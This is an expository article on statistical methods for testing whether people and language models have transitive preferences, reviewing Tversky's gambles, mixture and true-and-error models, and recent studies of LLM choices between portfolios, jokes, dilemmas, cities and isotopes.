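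Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C and picks the better option from each pair 70% of the time. If it answers each question once, and its answers are independent, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 14.7%. It produces the opposite cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 6.3%, so it produces a cycle 21% of the time. An agent that tosses a coin for every answer produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles. A researcher would need about 900 sets of three answers to distinguish 21% from 25% reliably.

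The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far an agent is from having a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an agent that chooses between options numbered from 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is that it prefers 0 to 2, its preferences contain one cycle. If the exception is that it prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100, even though there is still only one pair out of order. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) similarly objects to a study that classed 18 of its 30 participants as intransitive because they scored above 0.3 on a descriptive index that was not based on a model of choice.

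Repeating each question helps, but a few repeats are not enough for close pairs. If an agent chooses the option it prefers 60% of the time, the other option comes out ahead in about 13% of 20-repeat tests, and about 12% end in a tie. If all three pairs among three options are this close, the majority choices form a cycle in 8.5% of experiments even though the agent has a ranking. With 100 repeats, the wrong option comes out ahead 1.7% of the time. But if the agent chooses its preferred option 55% of the time, the wrong option still comes out ahead in about 13% of 100-repeat tests, because halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed.

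### Setting up the experiment

The researcher fixes the options and the agent before collecting answers. For a language model, fixing the agent means fixing the exact version of the weights, the prompt, the temperature, any truncation, and whether the model reasons first. Changing any of these partway through would mix answers from two agents.

Every pair needs the same number of repeats, in separate runs, with each option listed first half the time. Suppose a model is indifferent between A, B and C but picks whichever option comes first 70% of the time. If the prompts always read "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", the model will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. These rates violate both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Balancing the order would make all three rates 50%.

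Labels also need to be balanced, because a model may favour some letters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) asks language models about every pair from a set of 50 options, using four wordings, both orders and random letters as labels. But the published algorithm draws the two letters once per pair, so each option keeps its letter through all repeats of that pair, and balancing the order does not remove the letter bias. Suppose this bias adds half a logit to a randomly chosen option in each pair, and the model is otherwise indifferent. The model then picks the favoured option 62% of the time, and a quarter of all triples form a cycle in which each preference has that strength. Swapping the letters in half the runs would balance out the bias.

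Regenwetter and colleagues add that the usual tests are stricter than they seem when the agent has to choose an option, because they then check for strict rankings without ties or gaps. With five options, there are 120 such rankings and more than a thousand times as many transitive preference relations. An agent can therefore fail these tests without having intransitive preferences. Repeating the experiment with "no preference" as an allowed answer can show whether this has happened.

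The share of runs in which the agent picks an option estimates its choice probability. The researcher should record the wording, order and labels for every answer, since many of the checks below need them. Chawla and colleagues discard answers they cannot parse. That is reasonable if such answers are rare, but if a model refuses mainly when two options are close, discarding its refusals removes data where the test needs it most.

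### Testing the conditions in order

Testing starts with weak stochastic transitivity. If the estimated rates satisfy this condition, it fits the data perfectly and no test is needed. Otherwise, the test asks how often an agent that satisfies the condition would produce a violation this large by chance. The usual measure of the violation's size is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the data under the estimated rates with their probability under the best-fitting rates that the condition allows.

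The standard way to turn this ratio into a p-value gives wrong answers here. Suppose the hypothesis is that an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and the agent picks A in 6 of 20 runs. The estimated rate is 0.3, and the closest rate the hypothesis allows is 0.5. Twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 3.29, which gives a p-value of 0.07 under the ordinary chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. But if the true rate is one half, the observed rate will be at least one half in about half of all experiments, and the logarithm of the ratio will then be zero. The correct p-value is therefore half as large, 0.035. With many pairs, the correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, and the weights depend on the shape of the allowed region near the best fit. Tests that take this into account are called *order-constrained*.

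The next test checks the triangle inequality, which every mixture of rankings satisfies. Five options give ten triples with two possible cycles each, so there are 20 inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues test them jointly. To measure how often their test detects violations, they drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the allowed region and simulated 20 repeats per pair. The test rejected the mixture in 76.6% of cases. This figure averages over large and small violations, and the test will miss small ones more often.

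If either condition fails, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity must fail too. If both hold, the stronger conditions can show whether the noise is equal in size. To test the strong condition, Chawla and colleagues use a *bootstrap*, which simulates many data sets and compares them with the real one. They rank the options by average win rate. For each triple, they then calculate how far the best option's win rate against the worst falls short of the larger of the other two win rates. In the earlier unfamiliar-restaurant example, the shortfall is 76% minus 65%, or 11 percentage points.

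Chance alone can produce a shortfall. An agent that picks the better option from every pair 90% of the time satisfies the strong condition, yet with 20 repeats per pair, its estimated rates fall short in about 54% of experiments. Chawla and colleagues therefore fit a curve that predicts how often one option beats another from the difference in their average win rates. The curve can have any shape that never decreases. They use it to simulate 1,000 data sets of the same size and count how many have an average shortfall as large as the one in the real data.

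A rejection in this test rules out a single ranking with independent noise of equal size, but the choices could still come from a single ranking in which some pairs are hard to compare. The test also uses average win rates in place of the unknown scores, and Chawla and colleagues justify this only when the scores are close together. If a few options are far better than the rest, the curve may fit badly and the test may reject too often.

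### Comparing explanations on held-out pairs

Several explanations often pass these tests, and a more flexible one will always fit the data at least as well. It is fairer to compare how well each predicts choices between pairs that were not used to fit it. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, softmax noise predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, while a constant tremble predicts 73%.

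Chawla and colleagues divide the pairs into five groups, fit each model to four of them and use it to predict the fifth, rotating through all five groups. They hold out all the answers to a pair together, because a model fitted to some of them could predict the rest by memorising the pair's choice rate, without any ranking.

Chawla and colleagues compare three models: one ranking with softmax noise, the same ranking with occasional coin tosses, and a mixture of up to five noisy rankings. The comparison should also include a single ranking with noise that differs between pairs, because if the mixture predicts best, part of its advantage could come from pairs that are hard to compare. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

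### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences in people comes from an experiment with five gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a), an 8/24 chance of $4.75 (b), and so on up to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (e). Participants saw each chance as the black part of a disc, without numbers. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the higher payoff. But the difference in probability between a and e is large enough to notice, so they would choose e over a, completing a cycle.

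He screened 18 Harvard students with three repeats of five pairs and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose from every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make the repeats harder to remember. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the expected direction, and Tversky's test rejected the condition for five. One participant chose the higher payoff from every neighbouring pair at least 75% of the time, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another described almost exactly the rule Tversky had predicted.

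Tversky used the ordinary chi-square distribution. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct distribution and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years and fewer than 25 of this correction. They also argue that even a real violation of the weak condition would not show intransitive preferences, because a mixture of rankings can produce the same violation.

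They therefore tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequalities. The participant who rarely chose a over e chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These rates add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2, but with 20 repeats the standard error of the sum is about 0.17. In total, this participant's rates broke six inequalities, with a joint p-value of 0.34. Six of the eight participants had rates that broke at least one inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues count one of these results as significant, with a p-value of 0.01, although another participant's p-value rounds to 0.05. If the underlying choice probabilities of all eight satisfied the inequalities, at least one p-value would be 0.01 or lower by chance about 8% of the time.

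As Tversky pointed out, the screening does not bias the test of any one participant, because the screening answers were separate from the test answers. But it does mean the experiment cannot show how common such cycles are. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles: Tversky's gambles converted to 2007 dollars, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 data sets, 18 broke at least one inequality, but only two did so significantly.

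Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the two significant results to chance, since 54 tests at the 5% level can produce two or three false alarms. But both results came from the same person, with p-values below 0.01. If everyone satisfied the inequalities and the tests were independent, the probability that anyone would reach that level in two of the three sets is about 0.5%, so this participant may well violate the inequalities.

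The replication also confirms that counting cycles is misleading. Each data set contained 200 triples of single answers. The two data sets that significantly violated the inequalities had 29 and 46 cycles, while some of the others had as many as 55.

### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak, but objects that choice rates cannot show whether preferences are transitive. Imagine two people who each answer all three questions in 100 rounds. The first is transitive in every round, following the ranking A-B-C in 33 rounds, C-A-B in 33 and B-C-A in 34. The second is intransitive in every round, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds and making the opposite choices in the other 34. Both choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two thirds of the time, so both satisfy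 the triangle inequality.

Birnbaum therefore recommends analysing whole patterns of answers with a *true-and-error model*. In this model, a person has fixed true preferences within a block of questions, which may or may not be transitive, and makes independent errors when answering. The preferences can change between blocks. Each block contains the same question twice, so that the researcher can estimate the error rate from reversals. If a person truly prefers A to B in a share p of blocks and errs with probability e, the probability of choosing A both times is

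p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

The probability of a reversal is 2e(1 − e), whatever p is. If 18% of pairs of answers are reversals, e is therefore 10%.

Three questions have eight possible answer patterns, and errors can turn any true pattern into any of them. Birnbaum gives invented data in which a person chooses A over B in 79.5% of 200 rounds, B over C in 60% and A over C in 59.5%. These rates satisfy both the weak condition and the triangle inequality. But the most common pattern is a cycle, which occurs 71 times, compared with about 55 if the answers were independent. The true-and-error model fits well if the person truly has cyclic preferences in 66% of rounds and the ranking A-C-B in the rest, while no mixture of transitive patterns fits, even with errors.

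Birnbaum also argues that real answers are not independent. For 15 of the 18 participants in the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, two rounds of answers tended to be less alike the further apart they were. That would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. Participant 4 chose C over B, D over C, E over D and B over E in 12 of 20 rounds. An agent that draws a new ranking for every answer has at most a 32% chance of showing this cycle in any one round, and so at most a 0.8% chance of showing it in 12 or more of the 20. Birnbaum warns that this may still be chance, because five options contain five sets of four in which to look for a cycle.

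*Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) defends the original analysis. The triangle inequalities do not require independent answers or constant choice probabilities, although the statistical test does. If the inequalities hold at every moment, they also hold for the average. Cha and colleagues tested independence by counting how often participants switched between successive repeats of a pair. A person who chooses A with a constant probability θ should make 38θ(1 − θ) switches on average over 20 repeats. Of 540 such tests, only about 3% failed. They also report that two tests from Birnbaum's 2012 follow-up have unknown error rates and that the results do not replicate in the two thirds of the data he left out.

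But counting switches is a poor way to detect slow changes. A person whose rate of choosing one option fell from 70% to 30% halfway through would make about 8.1 switches on average instead of 9.5, with a standard error of about 2.2. The test would usually miss this change, so passing it is weak evidence that preferences stayed the same. The reply makes a stronger case about what the triangle inequalities assume than about whether the participants' answers were independent.

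Birnbaum's own results do not suggest that cyclic preferences are widespread either. In an earlier experiment with 327 people, he and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analysed. *Risky decision making* (2016) also reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. The remaining disagreement is mainly about method.

With a language model, separate runs make the answers independent, but they also remove the information that Birnbaum wants to use. Suppose one model follows a fixed cycle but errs a third of the time, while another picks one of three rankings at random for each answer. Both choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. If every answer comes from its own run, no number of answers to these questions can distinguish the two models. Asking all three questions in one run could distinguish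 them if the second model keeps the same ranking throughout. But the model can then see its earlier answers and may adjust later ones to match.

### Common errors

**Pooled prompts.** Regenwetter and colleagues describe an adviser who always meets her student at the place closest to where the adviser has just taught. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so her choices over the term form a cycle, although she has a clear ranking every day. Pooling answers to different wordings of a prompt can produce a cycle in the same way. If the cycle disappears when the researcher analyses each wording separately, as Chawla and colleagues do for every combination of wording and order, that is a sign that pooling produced it. Splitting the data leaves fewer answers in each group, so a cycle may stop being statistically significant without having disappeared.

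**Position bias** appears as a difference between how often an option is chosen when listed first and when listed second. The balanced rate, which averages the two orders, can hide a large difference: an option that wins 95% of the time when listed first and 40% when listed second averages 67.5%. Under softmax noise, balanced rates still satisfy the strong condition if the bias adds the same amount to the logit in every pair. If the bias varies between pairs, balanced rates can violate the condition, so the researcher should also test each order separately.

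**Memory between repeats.** People may remember an earlier answer, and a language model can read one if the questions share a conversation. A service may also return a stored answer instead of rerunning the model. Repeated answers then agree more often than independent answers would. Suppose the chance of choosing A over B is 70%. Two independent answers would agree 58% of the time. If any two of 20 answers agree 90% of the time instead, all 20 together give little more information about the 70% rate than one independent answer.

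**Reading logits after reasoning.** The logits for the final answer depend on the reasoning the model has just written, as in the earlier example with r1 and r2. This error shows up when the probabilities read from the logits vary between runs and don't match how often the model gives each answer. Averaging these probabilities over many complete runs gives the right rate.

Fifty options contain 19,600 triples, so testing each at the 5% level without correction could produce nearly a thousand false alarms, which tend to disappear in new data. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. For example, if one option in a pair is chosen at a true rate of 70% and the choice is repeated 20 times, an ordinary test against 50% detects the preference 42% of the time, but a test corrected for ten pairs detects it only 11% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend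 one joint test of all the inequalities. Another option is to look for suspicious cycles in half the runs and test only those cycles on the other half.

### From observed pattern to conclusion

The table assumes enough repeats to estimate the rates well, and balanced order and labels unless it says otherwise.

| Observed pattern | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cycles in single answers, without repeats | None, because a noisy agent with a ranking often produces them |
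| Strong, moderate and weak conditions and triangle inequality all hold | One ranking with noise of equal size can explain the pairwise choices |
| Only the strong condition fails | Independent noise of equal size is ruled out, but one ranking with unequal noise can explain the choices, and a mixture of rankings may do so too |
| Weak condition holds, triangle inequality fails | No mixture of rankings fits, but one ranking with some hard comparisons can |
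| Weak condition fails, triangle inequality holds | The agent follows no single ranking at least half the time in every pair; a mixture of rankings, limited attention or a noisy cycle may explain the choices |
| Weak condition and triangle inequality both fail | Neither a single majority ranking nor a mixture of rankings fits, so the agent evaluates options differently in different pairs |
| A cycle disappears within each wording or order | Pooling or position bias produced the cycle |
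| Adding an option raises another option's share | No mixture of rankings fits; possible causes include a decoy effect and deliberate mixing |
| Repeated answers agree more often than their rates imply | The answers are not independent, so the p-values are unreliable and the researcher should analyse whole blocks |
| A true-and-error model needs a cyclic pattern to fit repeated blocks | The agent has cyclic preferences within some blocks, if its errors are independent |
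| No significant violation, but few repeats | Undecided, because the test may have missed a real violation |

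## What the tests have found in language models

Two experiments from 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about language models because they tested different conditions on different kinds of choice. Buchanan and Foster found that models choosing between portfolios almost never had cyclic preferences. Chawla and colleagues concluded that no single ranking could explain how models chose between jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. Both teams tested Gemma 4 31B, and both findings apply to it.

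### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven models with public weights and five closed ones, none of which reasoned before answering. The options were 170 portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. Most menus appeared twice, with the portfolios swapped between the labels A and B, so the researchers could remove any bias towards one label. Suppose A leads B by 3 logits when A is the safer portfolio, and by 1 logit when B is. The preference for the safer portfolio is half the difference between the two leads, 1 logit, and the bias towards A is their average, 2 logits.

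All twelve models favoured the better portfolio in every pair where one had both a higher return and a lower risk. The table shows three other measures, on which a perfectly consistent model would score 1. It also shows the scale that converts utility into logits.

| Model | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
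| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.39 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.38 |
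| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.04 |

Buchanan and Foster's text gives a range of 0.957 to 1.000 for transitivity, which leaves out Claude 4.5 Haiku's 0.857. The measure looks at sets of three portfolios in which a model prefers A to B and B to C, and gives the share in which it also prefers A to C. A model with a random preference in each pair would therefore score 0.5.

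The seven open models each faced 180 sets of three portfolios, or 1,260 sets in total. Their scores imply cycles in at most 19 sets (1.5%), whereas random preferences would produce cycles in 25%. Sampling error cannot explain the few cycles, because the researchers read the logits directly, but the differences behind those cycles may be tiny. The test was also fairly easy, since one portfolio was better in both respects in a third of the comparisons. Haiku's lower score may partly reflect sampling error, because its choice probabilities come from 25 answers per menu, but GPT-4o had no cycles with the same number of answers.

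A model can avoid cycles and still rank the options differently when the wording changes. Llama 3.1 8B produced hardly any cycles within a wording, so its preferences were not incoherent there, but they depended strongly on the wording. With the original wording, its estimated risk aversion is 0.0091, which implies that it prefers a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20% to one with 18% and 40%. With a more compact layout, the estimate is 0.00015, which implies the opposite preference. For five of the other six open models, the estimates changed by less than a factor of two.

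### Position bias

A score near 0 on identical portfolios means that a model almost always gives the same letter. Random answers would score 1. Qwen 3 14B's score of 0.001 corresponds to giving one letter about 99.95% of the time. Because A always came first, the test cannot distinguish a bias towards the letter from a bias towards the first position. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they tried other labels, which suggests that the bias is towards position.

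A model that always takes the first of two identical portfolios can still have a stable ranking, because any way of breaking a tie is compatible with one. Position bias matters when the portfolios differ. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open models chose the same position both before and after the portfolios swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs in which the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier, and in 42% of pairs with about equal utility. Buchanan and Foster write that models show the bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, but these counts contradict that.

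The bias also varies between menus. Qwen 3 8B favoured A by 0.3 logits on average in the main set of menus, but favoured B by about 1 logit in randomly drawn ones. When four of the models reasoned before answering, the average bias grew in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits.

### Adding a clearly worse portfolio

Apart from the test with identical portfolios, the models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Buchanan and Foster tested by adding a clearly worse third portfolio. Gemma 4's index was 0.122, which corresponds to a change in the odds between the original two portfolios by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B's index was 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

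In utility terms, Gemma 4's preferences changed less than Llama's. Dividing the change in log-odds by each model's scale gives the change in utility, measured in percentage points of return, which is roughly 1.8 points for Gemma 4 and 4 points for Llama. Part of the variation in this index therefore reflects how decisive the models are. Similarly, when Buchanan and Foster trained one model to scales of 1, 2 and 4, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50.

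The result for Gemma 4 still counts against a mixture of rankings. At Gemma 4's scale, a portfolio that is 5 points worse than another gets well under 1% of the choices. If the third portfolio is almost never chosen, such a large change in the odds violates regularity, as in the earlier decoy example. However, adding a third option also changes the wording of the prompt, and that alone could have shifted the odds.

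### Jokes, dilemmas, cities and isotopes

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The study used the procedure described earlier, with 50 options per task. Some of the models reasoned before answering.

For nearly every combination of model and task, the bootstrap test described earlier rejected the hypothesis that choices come from a single ranking with independent noise of equal size. The violations remained when the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, which is good evidence that pooling different prompts did not cause them.

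In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete, so its majority choices form a full cycle. Chawla and colleagues do not report how common such cycles are. They report how often the strong condition fails, but the figures are inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on cities, the average is 5.7% of triples in the main text and 42% in the appendix. Neither figure is a rate of cycles, because the strong condition can fail without a cycle.

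To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several rankings. In their mixture model, each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, drawn with fixed probabilities. The model then either tosses a coin or follows the scores of that ranking with softmax noise. To summarise the result, they calculate an effective number of rankings,

exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ),

where πₖ is the probability of ranking k. Two equally likely rankings give 2, while a 90/10 split gives about 1.4.

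The table shows this number for each model and task. The figure in brackets is the average shortfall from the strong condition, in percentage points, beyond what chance would produce under a single ranking with equal noise. It is the median of the eight tests with fixed wording and order. An asterisk marks mixture fits that the researchers flag as unreliable.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
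|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (7.8) | 4.1 (2.1) | 1.6* (2.4) | 3.0 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 (2.6) | 2.0 (1.9) | 2.0 (1.2) | 2.2 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (4.1) | 1.0 (2.8) | 1.0 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (3.3) | 1.0 (3.1) | 3.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (9.2) | 1.0 (7.7) | 3.5* (5.8) | 4.9 (6.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* (3.9) | 4.5 (5.5) | 1.9 (3.8) | 3.0 (3.0) |
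| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (8.6) | 3.0* (not given) | 1.0 (1.7) | 1.1 (0.02) |

A statistically significant excess can be very small. Qwen 3.6's excess of 0.02 points on cities is significant but too small to matter in practice, while OLMo's excess of 9.2 points on moral dilemmas is substantial.

### Do the models have several rankings?

Chawla and colleagues write that no single ranking can explain the choices, but their test rules out only a single ranking with independent noise of equal size for every pair. A single ranking could still explain the choices if the noise were correlated, as they concede, or if some pairs were noisier than others.

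Moral dilemmas probably do have such pairs. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse hard ethical choices and may say that they are picking at random. The mixture model allows for random picks, but it assumes the same rate of coin tosses for every pair within a ranking. Suppose a language model has one ranking and picks A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 98%. If it finds the choice between A and C so troubling that it tosses a coin half the time, it will pick A over C only 74% of the time. The strong condition then fails, although the language model still has only one ranking.

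The table gives a further reason to doubt that mixtures of rankings explain all the violations. The excess shortfall still averages 3.3 points in the eight cases where the mixture model fits just one ranking, compared with 4.3 points in the 18 cases with an effective number above 1.5 and a reported shortfall. OLMo's choices between isotopes violate the strong condition by 7.7 points with a single ranking, so something other than a mixture must cause violations there. It may also contribute where the model fits several rankings. Two of the effective numbers are 4.9, close to the maximum of 5 that the fit allows, which suggests that even five rankings may not describe those choices well.

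Tests on held-out pairs give the mixture some support. It predicted choices clearly better than a single ranking did for moral dilemmas and half-lives, but the gain was small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute the weak results on jokes and cities to models having close to one ranking there, but their own estimates of the number of rankings exceed 1.5 for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities.

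The comparison also did not include the possibility of one ranking with noise that differs between pairs. Chawla and colleagues found that their method recovers up to four rankings well in simulated data. But they simulated the data from mixtures of rankings, so this check does not show how many rankings the method would find in data from one ranking with uneven noise.

It is also unclear when a model that does not reason before answering would draw its ranking. Such a model computes a single set of logits for the answer, and nothing earlier selects a ranking, apart from any formatting tokens that come before the answer. Qwen 2.5 14B answers this way, yet the fit gives it 4.5 rankings of isotopes. The mixture is at best a compact description of its choice probabilities. Chawla and colleagues accept this reading. They say that models behave *as if* they had several rankings, and they make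 no claim about the mechanism.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture model to people's answers to the moral dilemmas. The most common ranking, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives. This mixture is easier to interpret than one fitted to a language model's answers, because many different people gave the answers and the rankings may belong to different people.

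### Factual questions

Cities and isotopes have a correct order, so different values cannot explain inconsistent answers about them. The rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers differ mainly in where they place particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two rankings with a combined weight of 41% place it third, and the dominant ranking places it 41st. Among triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate the strong condition, compared with the average of 5.7% reported in the main text. Qwen 2.5 14B shows the same pattern for Louisville.

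Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. It suggests that the model has one ranking of most cities and a very uncertain estimate for Denver. That is independent noise of unequal size, like the diner's uncertainty about an unfamiliar restaurant, and explaining it doesn't require a second ranking of the other 49 cities. One could test this by removing Denver and a few similar cities and fitting the mixture again. If the extra rankings disappear, they reflected errors about those cities. The same test would be useful for jokes and dilemmas, which have no correct order to check for such errors.

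### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The main reason is that Buchanan and Foster tested only the direction of each preference, while Chawla and colleagues also tested its strength. The earlier agent with rates of 90%, 90% and 60% would pass Buchanan and Foster's test but fail the strong condition. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.968 for transitivity between portfolios is therefore consistent with its excess shortfall of 1.1 to 3.3 points in the other four tasks.

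The portfolios were also easier to rank consistently than the jokes. They differ in two numbers stated in the prompt, and a simple formula for return and risk accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps. Jokes have no such numbers, and one pair may share a topic and be easy to compare while another does not, which makes uneven noise more likely.

The form of the answer may matter too. Buchanan and Foster required a single token, while several of the models in the other study reasoned before they answered, which lets random sampling during the reasoning affect the choice. Nair and Wang found that models' value priorities changed even between long answers with different numbers of arguments. Buchanan and Foster did not report whether preferences stay transitive when models reason first, so their near-perfect scores apply only to immediate answers.

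The two teams correct for position bias differently. Suppose a model's logits favour A over B by 1, B over C by 1 and A over C by 2. It has no position bias in the first two pairs, but in the third it adds 4 logits to whichever option comes first. Buchanan and Foster's method recovers the gaps of 1, 1 and 2. Chawla and colleagues pool the choices from both orders, which gives choice rates of 73%, 73% and 56%. These rates violate the strong condition. This can happen because the bias differs between pairs, as it did in Buchanan and Foster's experiment.

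Testing each order separately does not solve this, because the bias is still there. Suppose three cities have scores of 1.4, 0.7 and 0, and a model adds 1 logit to whichever city is listed first. If the lower-scoring city is always listed first, the model picks the middle city over the top one 57% of the time, the bottom one over the middle one 57%, and the top one over the bottom one 60%. These preferences form a cycle, even though the model has a single ranking and a constant bias. The fixed letter labels mentioned earlier could have a similar effect. The analysis by Chawla and colleagues would be worth repeating with averaged log-odds and swapped letters.

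### One utility function plus noise

In the best-known work on language models' preferences, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected choices between 500 described outcomes from 23 models and fitted a utility to each outcome. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika's team treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation and found that the fitted preferences became more coherent as models grew larger. The preferences also held across translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing, labels and capitalisation. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models.

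A good fit shows that one ranking accounts for most choices, but not that the rest are all noise. The fitting method returns a utility for every outcome even if the choices contain some cycles. Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that the rest have some structure, usually amounting to a few percentage points.

Rejecting equal noise also leaves open models with a single utility function and unequal noise. When Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility experiment on a smaller scale, they gave each outcome its own amount of noise. Such a model permits violations of the strong condition, and it could give a city like Denver a middling score and a lot of noise. It would therefore be a fairer comparison for the mixture than the equal-noise models were.

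### Varying the context and the sampling separately

In the country experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, changing the context affected Llama-3.3-70B's choices far more than changing the temperature. Rewording the prompt also had little effect, with significant results in 3 of 30 tests. Across all five models, the context mattered in 37% of tests, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

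The utility experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and the shutdown of an AI. Each model chose 20 times between every pair in each of five contexts. The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, partly because the list included extremes such as nuclear war, which every model ranked near the bottom. But on average, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts.

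Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as the amount of money worth as much as one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure overstates the effect of context, because noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. If each estimate had a random error of 20%, the ratio would typically be about 1.6 even if context had no effect.

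These shifts are too systematic to be sampling noise, but they do not show incoherence. A model may rank countries one way in a news article and another way in a Reddit post, with no cycle in either ranking. It may also be predicting what each audience wants, and Trhlik and colleagues say they cannot distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences.

Context dependence suggests how a mixture could arise in models that reason before answering. Sampling can produce different reasoning on each run, and that reasoning can act like a change of context. A model that starts by discussing the passengers' ages may rank them differently than one that starts with their respect for traffic laws. Researchers could check this by sorting the answers by what the reasoning discusses first. If the violations shrink within each group, the model's ranking depends on its reasoning, but if they stay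 the same, uneven noise or position bias is more likely.

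## What random choice costs over a sequence of decisions

The money pump argument assumes that the agent accepts every trade, but a noisy agent sometimes refuses. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but acts on each preference only 70% of the time. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a penny. The agent accepts all three trades about 34% of the time. A trader who repeats each offer until the agent accepts can still collect pennies, but needs an average of about 4.3 offers for each one instead of 3.

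The same trader can make money from a noisy agent with a coherent ranking. Suppose the agent ranks A above B above C and picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 80% of the time. It mistakenly trades A for C 20% of the time, and it accepts all three trades in a row about 10% of the time. The patient trader now needs about 7.9 offers per penny.

### Expected losses and certain ones

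The trader doesn't need a cycle to exploit the coherent agent. He can simply ask it for money and give nothing in return. Suppose the agent has logistic noise, which *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) also uses as its example of noisy choice. At temperature T, the agent accepts a trade that costs it d in utility with probability 1/(1 + exp(d/T)). Its expected loss per offer is therefore

d/(1 + exp(d/T)).

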